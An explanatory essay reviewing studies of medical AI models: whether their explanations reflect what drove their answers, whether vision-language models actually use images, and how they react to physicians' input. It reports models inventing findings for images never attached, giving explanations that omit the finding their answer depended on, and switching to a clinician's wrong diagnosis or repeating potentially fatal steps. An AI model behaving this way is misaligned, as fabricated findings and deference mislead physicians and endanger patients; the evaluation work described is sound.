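Planted cues are artificial, and most of what moves a diagnosis should be in the case itself. Researchers can test those influences by removing one finding at a time. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, did this with 30 MedQA cases. GPT-4o rewrote each case without a particular finding, and the model under test answered every version 50 times. For each finding, the researchers then had two numbers: how far its removal shifted the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations presented it as a reason. They defined faithfulness as the match between the two:

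faithfulness = correlation between each finding's effect on the answers and how often the explanations cite it

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations cite findings in proportion to their influence on the answer, and a score of 0 would mean that citation and influence are unrelated. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores suggest that all three models' explanations were far from complete accounts of what influenced their answers. With so few cases, the estimates are very uncertain (Claude's 90 per cent interval runs from 0.01 to 0.59), so they don't establish that GPT-3.5 was more faithful than the newer models.

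One of the cases is a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She had low blood pressure and a slow pulse, was alert when she reached the hospital, insisted that she was fat, and refused fluids and meals. The task was to identify the best long-term treatment. Removing her mental status on arrival shifted Claude's answers more than removing any other finding, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less effect on its answers. A physician reading these explanations would see sensible reasons but could not tell that Claude's answer depended heavily on her mental status.

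Afolabi and colleagues had each model support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question, then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only 10 to 12 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that many of the stated reasons had not produced the answer.

That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that removing a single step cannot distinguish a reason the model didn't need from one that overlaps with the rest of the case. In Afolabi and colleagues' own example, a baby boy has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and a distinctive blood smear, which together indicate a rare inherited disease called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" left the next sentence, which also mentioned his bacterial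 infections. Even with no mention of infection, the hair and blood smear would still point to the same disease.

Good physicians would often fail this test too. If someone deleted the night sweats from the record of the man with the cough, his physician might still diagnose tuberculosis from the weight loss and the X-ray. She would not have been wrong to list the night sweats among her reasons.

Afolabi and colleagues also write that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, but their figures show the opposite. With GPT-5, removals corrected 31 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled 5 per cent of the right ones. GPT-5 had started with 8 wrong answers and 92 right ones per 100 questions, so removals corrected about 2.5 answers and spoiled about 4.6, and accuracy fell from 92 to 90 per cent.

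Bolla and colleagues tested six models, most of them open, on 150 MedQA questions. Removing a concept that a model had cited changed its answer only 23 per cent of the time. The answer changed in 21 per cent of cases when it was originally right and 40 per cent when it was originally wrong. They call this a correctness paradox and suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

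Overlapping evidence could produce the same pattern. In an easy case several findings point to one disease, so removing any one of them doesn't change the answer, whereas a wrong answer may be so unstable that almost any change to the case will alter it. Some of the removals that seemed to matter may also have changed the answer by chance. When Bolla and colleagues only reworded the questions, the six models changed their answers about 22 per cent of the time on average, nearly as often as when a cited concept was missing.

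The warning about using one model to confirm another has a similar weakness. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of the concepts they cited overlapped. Yet when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3 to 14 per cent. The low overlap between models may just reflect how much each one varies in selecting and wording its reasons.

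Matton and colleagues provide the most useful evidence of these studies. They collected 50 answers per version, enough to separate a real shift from noise, and their score also penalizes explanations that omit an influential finding. But they too mostly removed one finding at a time, and they acknowledge that their method can fail when findings are related, as symptoms of a single disease usually are.

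### Changing "right" to "left" in the reasoning

Bhowal and colleagues changed the reasoning itself. Their test, CoT-Mediate, works like this for a hypothetical question about the man's X-ray:

1. The model sees the X-ray and the question "Is the opacity in the right lung?" It generates "There is an opacity in the right upper lobe" and answers "yes".
2. GPT-4o-mini changes exactly one clinical detail in that reasoning, here "right" to "left", and records the answer that the edited version implies, which is "no".
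3. The case is eligible only if the implied answer differs from the model's original one.
4. The researchers give the model the edited reasoning, with the same image and question, and collect a new answer.
5. If the new answer is "no", it followed the reasoning. If it is still "yes", the answer and the reasoning are "decoupled".

The result is a share of the eligible cases:

Mediation Faithfulness Score = cases where the answer moves to what the edited reasoning implies / all eligible cases

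The score is the percentage of eligible cases in which the answer moves as implied. To check that the models were reacting to the changed fact and not just to new wording, Bhowal and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword the reasoning without changing any facts. The rewording changed at most 3.3 per cent of the answers.

Two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, answered yes-or-no and similar closed questions from VQA-RAD, a set of questions that clinicians wrote about radiology images. The models received edited reasoning in two ways. In one, it appeared in a new prompt under the label "Evidence", with an instruction to base the answer only on that text. In the other, it appeared where the model's own reasoning would normally go, so the model only had to continue with the answer.

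| | Edit shown as evidence | Edit placed in the model's own reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

LLaVA-Med looks mostly unfaithful in the first column and mostly faithful in the second, though the model, images and edits were the same. On cases eligible under both methods, the two methods' results differed by 39.8 percentage points for LLaVA-Med (95 per cent interval 35.2 to 44.6) and 4.9 for MedGemma (0.3 to 9.3).

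The two methods differ in how they present text to the model. The first labels it as evidence, an outside claim that the model can compare with the image but may also adopt only because the prompt tells it to. When Bhowal and colleagues removed that instruction, MedGemma changed its answer in 46.9 per cent of cases instead of 55.9, while LLaVA-Med's rate barely changed. The second method puts the text where the model's own reasoning would be, without a label or instruction. A language model generates each word from the words before it, and those words now include "left", much as if the model had generated it. Bhowal and colleagues therefore regard the second method as the stronger test and the first as a lower bound on how much a model uses its reasoning.

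The second method is closer to what a physician wants to know, but I would be careful with the 73.5 per cent. LLaVA-Med's "reasoning" averaged fewer than 11 words. One example stated that the heart appeared enlarged, which only restates the answer if the question is whether the heart is enlarged. Edits that made a finding present or absent accounted for more than half of LLaVA-Med's eligible cases, and its answers followed the edit in 86 per cent of those cases. Answering "no" after "the heart is not enlarged" shows consistency, which is much weaker than working through evidence to a conclusion.

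Changing the side named in a model's reasoning, as in the right-to-left example, often failed to change its answer to match. LLaVA-Med's answer followed only 5 of 29 such changes, and MedGemma's followed 18 of 38. With the evidence label, the figures were 1 of 29 and 10 of 38. Bhowal and colleagues point out that confusing left and right is a known cause of operations on the wrong side of the body. Even if an explanation correctly places a tumour on the left, the physician can't assume that the rest of the model's answer reflects this. But the samples are small, and no radiologist checked the implied answers. If GPT-4o-mini sometimes recorded "no" as the implied answer when the edit should not have changed it, a model that rightly kept its answer would appear to ignore its reasoning.

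A high faithfulness score also has a drawback, because following an edit usually made a right answer wrong. With the edits shown as evidence, LLaVA-Med lost 86 of its 265 right answers on yes-or-no questions, and MedGemma lost 172 of 374. A model that looked again at the image and ignored the false sentence would score lower on faithfulness but be better for the patient. MedGemma was much more accurate than LLaVA-Med before the edits (80.8 against 57.2 per cent), which may be one reason its answers followed edits to its own reasoning less often.

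CoT-Mediate establishes that these models' reasoning can determine their answers, but a model following an edited sentence does not prove that the original sentence produced the original answer. In the unedited case, the image and the reasoning agree, and either could have been enough for a "yes". *A rubric landscape* makes the general point that a changed answer after an intervention does not by itself show that the first explanation was faithful.

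### The same sentence from four sources

Bhowal and colleagues also varied the stated author of the edited text. They gave each model identical text under four labels, without the instruction to rely on it. The table shows how often the models switched to the answer the text implied.

| Label on the text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 24.2% | 46.1% |
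| "A medical student's note" | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| "Your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

LLaVA-Med's answers followed the senior radiologist and the student equally often. MedGemma's followed the student 3.6 points less often than the senior radiologist, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

LLaVA-Med adopted edits only 16.0 per cent of the time when the text was described as its own finding, but 73.5 per cent of the time when the same kind of edit was put in place of its own reasoning. Bhowal and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to treat users' claims as authoritative and their own as open to revision. They attribute all of LLaVA-Med's variation between labels to the "own finding" label, but more than half of the drop from 34.3 to 16.0 per cent already appears when the text is attributed to a radiologist. LLaVA-Med may give less weight to any text with a named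 author, and slightly less still to its own.

Pasting a model's earlier reasoning into a new conversation and asking about it is a poor way to find out whether the first answer depended on that reasoning. The model may treat pasted text quite differently from reasoning it has just generated.

### Current commercial models

Physicians mostly use large commercial models, and outsiders can't run the stronger version of CoT-Mediate on those because it requires placing text in the model's own reasoning, which the companies generally don't let them access. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, states that the reasoning is not visible through the company's programming interface. Anthropic's documentation states that the displayed reasoning is a summary, never the raw chain of thought.

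Even if a model's answer follows faithfully from a long chain of reasoning, a summary of that reasoning may omit the step that mattered. If the summary doesn't mention a suggestion the physician made, she cannot tell whether the suggestion had no influence, influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning, or appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the summary.

The companies themselves can test the full reasoning. Anthropic did so in 2025 by giving hints to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to DeepSeek's R1, and reported some negative results. Those models are now old, as are the ones that Afolabi et al. and Matton et al. tested. Newer models give more accurate answers, but Moll et al. found that accuracy and explanation quality don't always go together, so the explanations may not have improved as much. There is very little public evidence from medical cases either way for the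 strongest current models.

### Useful without being faithful

Arguably, a physician doesn't need a faithful explanation as long as it helps her get the diagnosis right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* treats a plausible but unfaithful explanation as potentially the worst case, but *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets someone verify the answer. People often reach a conclusion quickly and construct the argument afterwards, and that argument is still useful to others if it is sound and they can check it.

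The paper's main example is a maze. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace the path and confirm it, however the AI found it. Similarly, if a model diagnoses tuberculosis and points to a sputum result the physician had overlooked, she can open the laboratory report and see that the test found the bacteria. Her confidence then rests on the report, whether the model's answer depended on the sputum result or on the clinic's printed code.

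Most reasons given for a diagnosis don't settle it. If a model diagnoses tuberculosis and cites night sweats and a lung opacity, the physician can confirm that both are present, but that doesn't verify the diagnosis, because both are also compatible with lung cancer. *In Search of Verifiability* describes a similar problem in a maze with three exits, where the AI claims that one exit has the shortest path. Drawing the path to that exit doesn't help much, because the person also needs to see the paths to the other two. A differential diagnosis usually requires the same kind of comparison. An explanation that sets out the evidence for and against tuberculosis, cancer and pneumonia gives the physician more to check than a one-sided case for tuberculosis, even if neither explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

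The physician also needs to know enough to check the explanation. The radiologists shown a chain of thought knew enough, but most of the primary care physicians judging skin photographs did not. Checking also has to be quicker than making the diagnosis from scratch, or the explanation saves no work.

So the reply holds when an explanation points the physician to evidence that she can inspect for herself, that she understands, and that largely decides between the likely diagnoses. A citation to a guideline can meet these conditions for a question about treatment, and a laboratory result can meet them for an infection. A model's description of a faint shadow that she cannot see on the X-ray does not meet them, because she would have to trust the model about both the shadow and its significance.

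The reply is also limited to the patient in front of her. A physician who reads a model's explanations for months will form a view of what it is good at and rely on that view in cases she can't check. If the explanations keep citing the shape of the opacity while the answers depend on the printed code, she will trust the model's reading of opacities and be misled when a patient arrives from a different clinic. Similarly, after a missed cancer, the hospital's investigators could correct every flaw they found in the model's stated reasoning without fixing the cause of the error.

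## How can one check that the model has used the image?

A vision-language model could diagnose the man with the cough from his history alone and still describe an opacity in the upper lung, where tuberculosis often shows. The diagnosis and the description would both be true, so his physician would have no reason to suspect that the model had not used the image. The most direct way to check is to remove or change the image and compare the answers.

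### Removing the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 subjects, from chest X-rays to birds, and the models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-5 wrote a full chest X-ray report with normal findings. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with textbook details. The researchers call these invented images mirages.

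The rate rose to between 90 and 100 per cent for most models when the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence. Models detected the missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through the programming interfaces that hospital software would use. But adding a line that said there was one attachment brought the apps to similar rates.

In a clinic, an upload can fail, or software can pass on the text without the scan, so it matters what models then invent. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It often declined or reported a normal result, but overall it more often named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma. The prompt partly invited this by stating that an image was attached and asking for a "final diagnosis". *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers another explanation,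 which is that images get into training data because they are noteworthy, so a model tends to replace a missing image with a noteworthy one. Training data also never contain missing or mismatched images, so a model that ignores the image can do almost as well in training as one that uses it, if the text reveals enough.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, and calculated a mirage score for each model:

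mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

One of the benchmarks, MicroVQA, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8 per cent of them correctly without the images (456 questions) and 61.5 per cent with them. Its mirage score is the first percentage divided by the second, or 71 per cent. Across the six benchmarks, the four models tested had average mirage scores of 70 to 80 per cent.

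The score makes the images seem less important than they are because it gives credit for lucky guesses. Random guessing on five-option questions would get 20 per cent right, which is enough for a score of 33 per cent. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's results lowers its score from 71 to 57 per cent. The problem is worse on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get half right.

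To avoid this problem in another analysis, the researchers discarded every question that GPT-5.1 or either of two Gemini models had answered correctly without images, which left 240 of the 1,042. With the images, GPT-5.1 got 15.4 per cent of these right, less than would be expected from random guessing. It seems to have kept many of the wrong answers that the text alone suggested. On a broader set of medical questions it got 41.1 per cent right, so adding the images corrected its answers more often there.

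### How a text-only model beat radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

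It could do this because the questions contain clues. If, say, the longest option is usually right, or tubes are usually in the wrong place when a question asks about their position, a model can learn this from 100,000 examples. The radiologists had no such practice and were presumably trying to read the X-rays. So a high score on such a test can't establish that a model reads X-rays well.

The small model also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own, so reading an explanation isn't enough to tell whether a model used the image. A model without an image describes one that would justify its answer, and the description reads as if the image were real. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model gave the same answer, with detailed visual reasoning, for the correct radiology image and for a shuffled one. A physician looking at the X-ray can catch a description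 that doesn't match it, but not one that matches only because most patients with that history have the same finding.

### Newer models without an image

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prompts stated that an image was attached, and most also gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models had to fill in a form but could leave the diagnosis blank.

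Gemini almost always left the diagnosis blank. GPT-5.4 invented one for 11 per cent of the X-ray prompts and 19 per cent of the skin prompts that contained no patient details, and did so much more often when details were included. For a 32-year-old Black man's chest X-ray, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black Americans, in 77 of 100 runs. Claude usually declined, but when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude declined every time.

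These results look better than those in *Mirage*, though the blank field made declining easier. They also show that a small change of wording can hide the problem from a tester. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the accompanying text acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still contained a diagnosis. A physician reading the text would notice this, but if hospital software copied only the diagnosis field, the record would omit the acknowledgement.

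A model that invents an image when given none may still use an X-ray when given one. Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and Asadi told Live Science that models are "very good at interpreting images" (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*). To test whether a model uses its image, researchers need to replace that image with a different one.

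### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), using eight openly available systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Suppose the question is whether a patient has a collapsed lung, and the model correctly answers "yes". The answer should stay the same if the researchers substitute the X-ray of another patient with a collapsed lung, and change to "no" if they substitute one from a patient without. The table shows how often each system changed an answer that had been right for the original X-ray.

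| System | Changed when the new X-ray had the same finding status | Changed when it had the opposite status |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal system | 0% | 100% |
| RAD-DINO (image only, no text) | 18% | 60% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Two language models without the image | 0% | 0% |

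Lotfinia and colleagues class the first four real systems as using the image, because their answers changed much more often when the finding changed than when it did not. They call Mistral unstable because its answers changed about equally often in both cases. LLaVA-Med received the X-rays but answered "yes" to everything, which puts it in the same class as the two language models that received only the question. The classes were the same on X-rays from a second hospital. The results for LLaVA-Med and Mistral may understate how well the original models perform, since the researchers ran converted or compressed versions and did not compare them with the originals.

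Even the systems that used the image kept about half of their answers when the new patient's image showed the opposite finding, so those answers were wrong. A changed answer doesn't prove that a model recognized the finding, because X-rays that show a collapsed lung often also show a chest drain, and the model could be responding to the drain.

Accuracy alone would have hidden all this. One language model that received no images scored 55.3 per cent over all the questions, ahead of both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8 per cent because it nearly always answered "yes". The same study shows why removing the image is a weaker test than swapping it. When the researchers removed every X-ray and showed visual noise or a photograph of a cat instead, Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so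 their accuracy depended only on how many of the right answers were "no".

### Hiding or erasing the finding

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen changed between 18 and 34 per cent of their right answers. When the researchers hid an area of the same size in a comparable position instead, the models changed about 10 to 15 per cent. So the marked area mattered, but the models still gave most of their right answers when it was hidden.

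The models were not necessarily guessing, since two radiologists who took the same test on 100 X-rays changed 38 and 13 per cent of their right answers. A radiologist can often infer what is under a black rectangle from the rest of the picture, and one of the two judged that only half of the marked areas covered the main location of the finding. The radiologists were clearly better at reading whole X-rays, scoring 82 and 86 per cent on a balanced set of 200, while the models scored between 50 and 73, though the models saw the images at less than half the resolution in each direction.

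A subtler way to alter the image is to erase the finding and fill the gap with normal-looking tissue. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) did this with colonoscopy pictures and several kinds of scan. The tests, at the end of October 2026, covered nine current commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4. For comparison, Gurram also edited an area of the same shape elsewhere in each image, leaving the finding intact.

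The models still reported 41 to 62 per cent of the findings that Gurram had erased from the images. On untouched images without any finding, they reported one only 9 to 31 per cent of the time. They were using the images to some extent, because they denied or declined to judge a finding 27 to 47 percentage points more often when it had been erased than when the edit was elsewhere.

Some of the "erased" findings may still have been visible. For example, a tumour can displace the tissue around it, and filling in the tumour leaves that displacement. Two trainee physicians who did not know which images Gurram had edited also reported the finding in 55 per cent of their readings of erased images. Their readings indicated successful erasure only in colonoscopy, where a polyp is easier to remove cleanly. The models still reported about 45 per cent of the erased polyps, which is the best evidence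 that the newest models sometimes report what the question suggests.

Gurram then trained a small model on edited images, and it reported only 1 per cent of the erased polyps. But on X-rays from another source it missed all 48 collapsed lungs, apparently because its early training included only four images of the condition. After retraining with more examples, it found 53 of 100. Someone who measured only how rarely a model reports erased findings would have chosen this model without learning that it could not detect a collapsed lung.

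### Boxes beside the reasoning

The tests so far show whether an answer depends on the image, but not which part of the image a particular sentence came from. One way to link a sentence to its part of the image is to train the model to draw a box around an area before describing it. For this purpose, Le-Duc and colleagues collected the S-Chain images, which are slices of brain MRI scans from people with and without dementia. Three doctors marked the relevant areas, described them, graded brain shrinkage on standard scales and gave a diagnosis. The work took about 2,100 hours.

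Training the medical model ExGra-Med on all four steps raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 60.4 per cent. Training it on reasoning written by GPT-4.1 helped less. Yet the boxes the model drew overlapped with the doctors' boxes by only 25 per cent on average, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

Le-Duc and colleagues then checked whether the boxes affected the diagnosis. Accuracy rose by only about 2 points when they replaced the model's boxes with the doctors', but reached 99 per cent when they also gave it the doctors' descriptions. The diagnosis therefore depended almost entirely on the words, which isn't surprising because a description such as "no atrophy" nearly gives away the diagnosis. The model did better when the researchers drew the box on the image (73 per cent) than when they supplied its coordinates as text (62 per cent), which suggests that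 it had trouble matching the coordinates to a place in the image.

On this evidence, a physician who sees a box around the hippocampus beside a sentence about shrinkage shouldn't assume that the sentence describes what is in the box. The evidence is limited, though, because the 12,000 images come from 64 patients, only nine of whom were in the test set.

### Heat maps that miss the evidence

Heat maps seem to avoid this problem, because software calculates them from the model's workings or from its responses to altered images. But they did not protect clinicians from a biased model in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, and there is now good evidence that heat maps for vision-language models often mark the wrong area.

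To test a heat map, one needs to know which area the model used. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, found such cases in three steps:

1. They kept only the questions about chest X-rays that a model answered correctly.
2. They edited the finding out of the area that experts had marked, and kept the cases where the model's answer changed.
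3. They edited the rest of the X-ray instead, and kept the cases where the answer stayed the same.

In the remaining cases, the marked area must have contained something the answer depended on. Xiong and colleagues then applied 11 existing methods to six open models. On three collections of X-rays, the best method for each had an average overlap of 39, 14 and 23 per cent with the marked area. The method that came first on two of the collections included nearly all of the marked area every time, which suggests that it coloured most of the X-ray and so would not help a radiologist see what the answer depended on.

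Simply asking a model to mark its evidence also worked badly, with overlaps of 2 to 8 per cent. The scoring partly explains these low figures. If a model used only a small part of the marked area, a perfect map would show only that part and score badly. But the methods also did poorly at keeping within the marked area, which the scoring doesn't explain.

Xiong and colleagues' own method did better, with overlaps of 54, 15 and 33 per cent. It blanks out one part of the anatomy at a time, such as the left lung or the heart, and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole reports. For each phrase, a second system finds the matching area of the image, alters it and has the model write the report again. If "opacity in the right upper lobe" still appears after the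 right upper lobe has been made unreadable, the phrase probably did not come from that area. This check does not require a correct report for comparison, but it fails if the second system picks the wrong area.

### Images that show what would change the answer

A heat map can show which part of an image a model relied on, but not which feature of that part. If the map highlights a mole, the model could be responding to its colour, its border or a hair lying across it. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, an influential study of five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. The study was done before vision-language models were common in medicine.

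A generative model altered photographs of skin until a classifier's prediction changed, while keeping the pictures realistic. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences. If the version classified as melanoma had darker, more irregular pigment, the classifier was probably using pigment, as a dermatologist would. The classifiers responded to pigment patterns, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which should not matter.

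The generative model produced only pictures, so physicians had to work out what had changed and whether it was medically relevant. They could describe only differences they could see, and an alteration may change several things at once. The audit would also be harder to repeat for a chatbot, because a classifier returns a number that a generative model can raise or lower in small steps, while a chatbot returns a page of text that may vary between runs.

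### Checks at the bedside

A physician can easily check how confident a model is and whether it keeps its answer when questioned, but neither is much use for telling whether it used the image. Lotfinia and colleagues found that the models that used the X-ray were, if anything, slightly less confident when a right answer depended on the marked area. *Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is more likely to keep its answer when it has seen the image. A leading vision-language model was given 60 Italian exam questions with either the real medical image or a blank one. When asked whether it was sure, it changed its answer in 62.5 per cent of cases with the real image and 51.8 per cent with the blank one. Challenging the model was also harmful, because when it had started with the right answer, nearly all the lasting changes were to a wrong one.

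In 35 of the 60 blank cases, the model remarked that the image was missing or unusable, but in 29 of those it answered confidently anyway. A physician should take such a remark seriously wherever it appears in the text. The lack of a remark is weak evidence that the model used the image, since the model made none in the other 25 blank cases.

She can check more reliably with a few minutes and a second conversation. She might first ask about something the X-ray shows but the history doesn't reveal, such as whether the patient has a pacemaker. A wrong answer may mean that the model didn't receive the image. If the answer is right, the model probably received it, but may still have based its diagnosis on the history.

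To test the diagnosis, she can open a new conversation, give the same history and attach a normal chest X-ray from a teaching collection. If the model again describes an opacity in the right upper lung, it is reporting something that is not in the image. If it reports a clear X-ray but still suggests tuberculosis because of the night sweats and weight loss, that is reasonable, and it shows that the diagnosis rests mostly on the history. She should repeat the test once or twice because answers vary, and keep the substitute X-ray out of the patient's record. Physicians won't do this for every patient, but it is sensible before relying on a new tool.

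### Checks for hospitals and developers

One swap can expose a failure, but to estimate how often the model fails, a hospital needs a few hundred X-rays with known findings. With about 400 cases, it could estimate the share of answers that change, to within 5 percentage points. The cases should include patients without the finding, because otherwise a model that always answers "yes" would appear to perform very well. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models, and the hospital can repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model.

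The hospital can also prevent some mirages. Its software can check that an image has arrived before asking the model for a diagnosis, and reject any diagnosis made without one. It could even ask the model every question twice, with and without the image, and alert the physician when the answers match. Asadi and colleagues report that a heart-imaging system that makes comparisons of this kind produced no mirages and lost no accuracy. If both answers for the man with the cough were "tuberculosis", the diagnosis might still be correct, but his physician would know not to count the model's reading of the X-ray as separate evidence.

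Other checks require access to the model's internal calculations. Many heat maps depend on these, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that answering without an image leaves a recognizable trace in a model's internal activity. A developer could look for that trace while the model is running, but a hospital that rents a commercial model can't. Only a developer can retrain a model that fails, and Gurram's results on collapsed lungs are a reason to test the retrained version on findings the repair was not meant to affect.

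## Can a physician correct the model?

Suppose a model leaves the failed antibiotics out of its summary of the man with the cough and ranks pneumonia first. If his physician notices, she could change "pneumonia" to "tuberculosis" in the draft, but the rest of the text would stay the same, perhaps including a plan for more antibiotics. She could tell the model she thinks it is wrong and see whether its answer changes. Or she could add the failed antibiotics to the findings the model works from and run the diagnosis again, so that the correction can change the ranking and the plan.

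Most of the evidence concerns conversation and edited drafts. In conversation, the main danger is that the model defers to the physician when the physician is wrong.

### When the physician shares her own list

For *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), Lopez, Everett and colleagues turned 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into vignettes. They tested eight models, most at several levels of reasoning, for a total of 21 versions. Each version diagnosed every case 20 times alone, 20 times after reading a good list of diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times after reading a flawed one. The good list came from the published discussion and contained the right diagnosis. For the flawed list, the researchers deleted that diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced physician might suggest. In the prompt, they told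 the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the physician.

The good list made all 21 model versions more likely to include the right diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. The flawed list lowered that likelihood by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 versions. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points and Llama 3.3 lost 17.2, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with its reasoning switched off, but only 1.7 to 4.4 at higher reasoning settings. However, more reasoning did not consistently protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the flawed list.

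The gain of 20.4 and the loss of 5.4 do not show that sharing a list does more good than harm. As Lopez and colleagues acknowledge, a model could get the whole gain by copying the list. A physician whose list contains the right diagnosis also has less to gain from seeing it on the model's. The loss affects patients whose disease she has missed, the cases in which she most needs a second opinion. The flawed list was also a fairly mild test, since it left out the right diagnosis but did not emphasize a wrong one.

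The researchers also gave GPT-4o lists of diagnoses that real physicians had written in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The model's answers shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's list 8.3 per cent of the time when it was not given the list and 79.4 per cent when it was.

The models also repeated bad next steps from the flawed lists. Clinicians rated how much harm each step could do. Over 20 runs, GPT-4o repeated 78 per cent of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11 per cent. Gemini's overlap with the harmful steps hardly rose when it was given the list, so it might have recommended most of the repeated steps anyway.

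### What agreement is worth

A model that moves towards the physician's view can stay equally accurate but become a much worse second opinion. Suppose a physician diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly. A model that has not seen her answers also gets 80 right, and it is as accurate on the patients she got right as on those she got wrong. Both are then right about 64 patients and both are wrong about 4. Suppose they name the same wrong disease for 2 of those 4.

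When a physician types her diagnosis into the prompt, the model switches to it in half the cases where its answer would otherwise have differed from hers.

| Out of 100 patients | Model has not seen her diagnosis | Model has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 80 | 80 |
| Physician and model agree | 66 | 83 |
| They agree and are right | 64 | 72 |
| She is wrong and the model disagrees | 18 | 9 |

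The model's accuracy is unchanged because switching to her answer corrected 8 of its mistakes and made 8 of its right answers wrong. A hospital that measured only accuracy would see nothing wrong. But the model now disagrees with her on 9 of her 20 mistakes, down from 18. When they agree, the chance that she is wrong has risen from 3 to 13 per cent. If the model always switched to her answer, they would agree about every patient, and she would learn nothing from its agreement.

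A physician can't tell from a single answer whether the model has absorbed her ideas. Lopez and colleagues point out that she can at least see when a model openly agrees with her, whereas a model that has absorbed her ideas can present them as independent analysis.

### Arguing with the model

In a further experiment, each model chose a final diagnosis and a scripted clinician then disputed it. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a wrong but plausible one if the model was right. The table shows how often some of the models switched when the clinician gave reasons. The last column divides the first percentage by the second.

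| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 4 |

The ratio measures how much a physician can learn from the model giving in. Suppose either she or the model is right, and she considers both equally likely. If GPT-4o gives in, she should raise her estimate that she is right from 50 to only 51 per cent. If GPT-5 with reasoning gives in, she should raise it to about 80 per cent. If GPT-5 refuses, she should lower it only to about 44 per cent, because the model also resisted nearly three quarters of the correct arguments. These figures are rough because the two columns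 come from different cases and the models were probably wrong more often on the harder ones.

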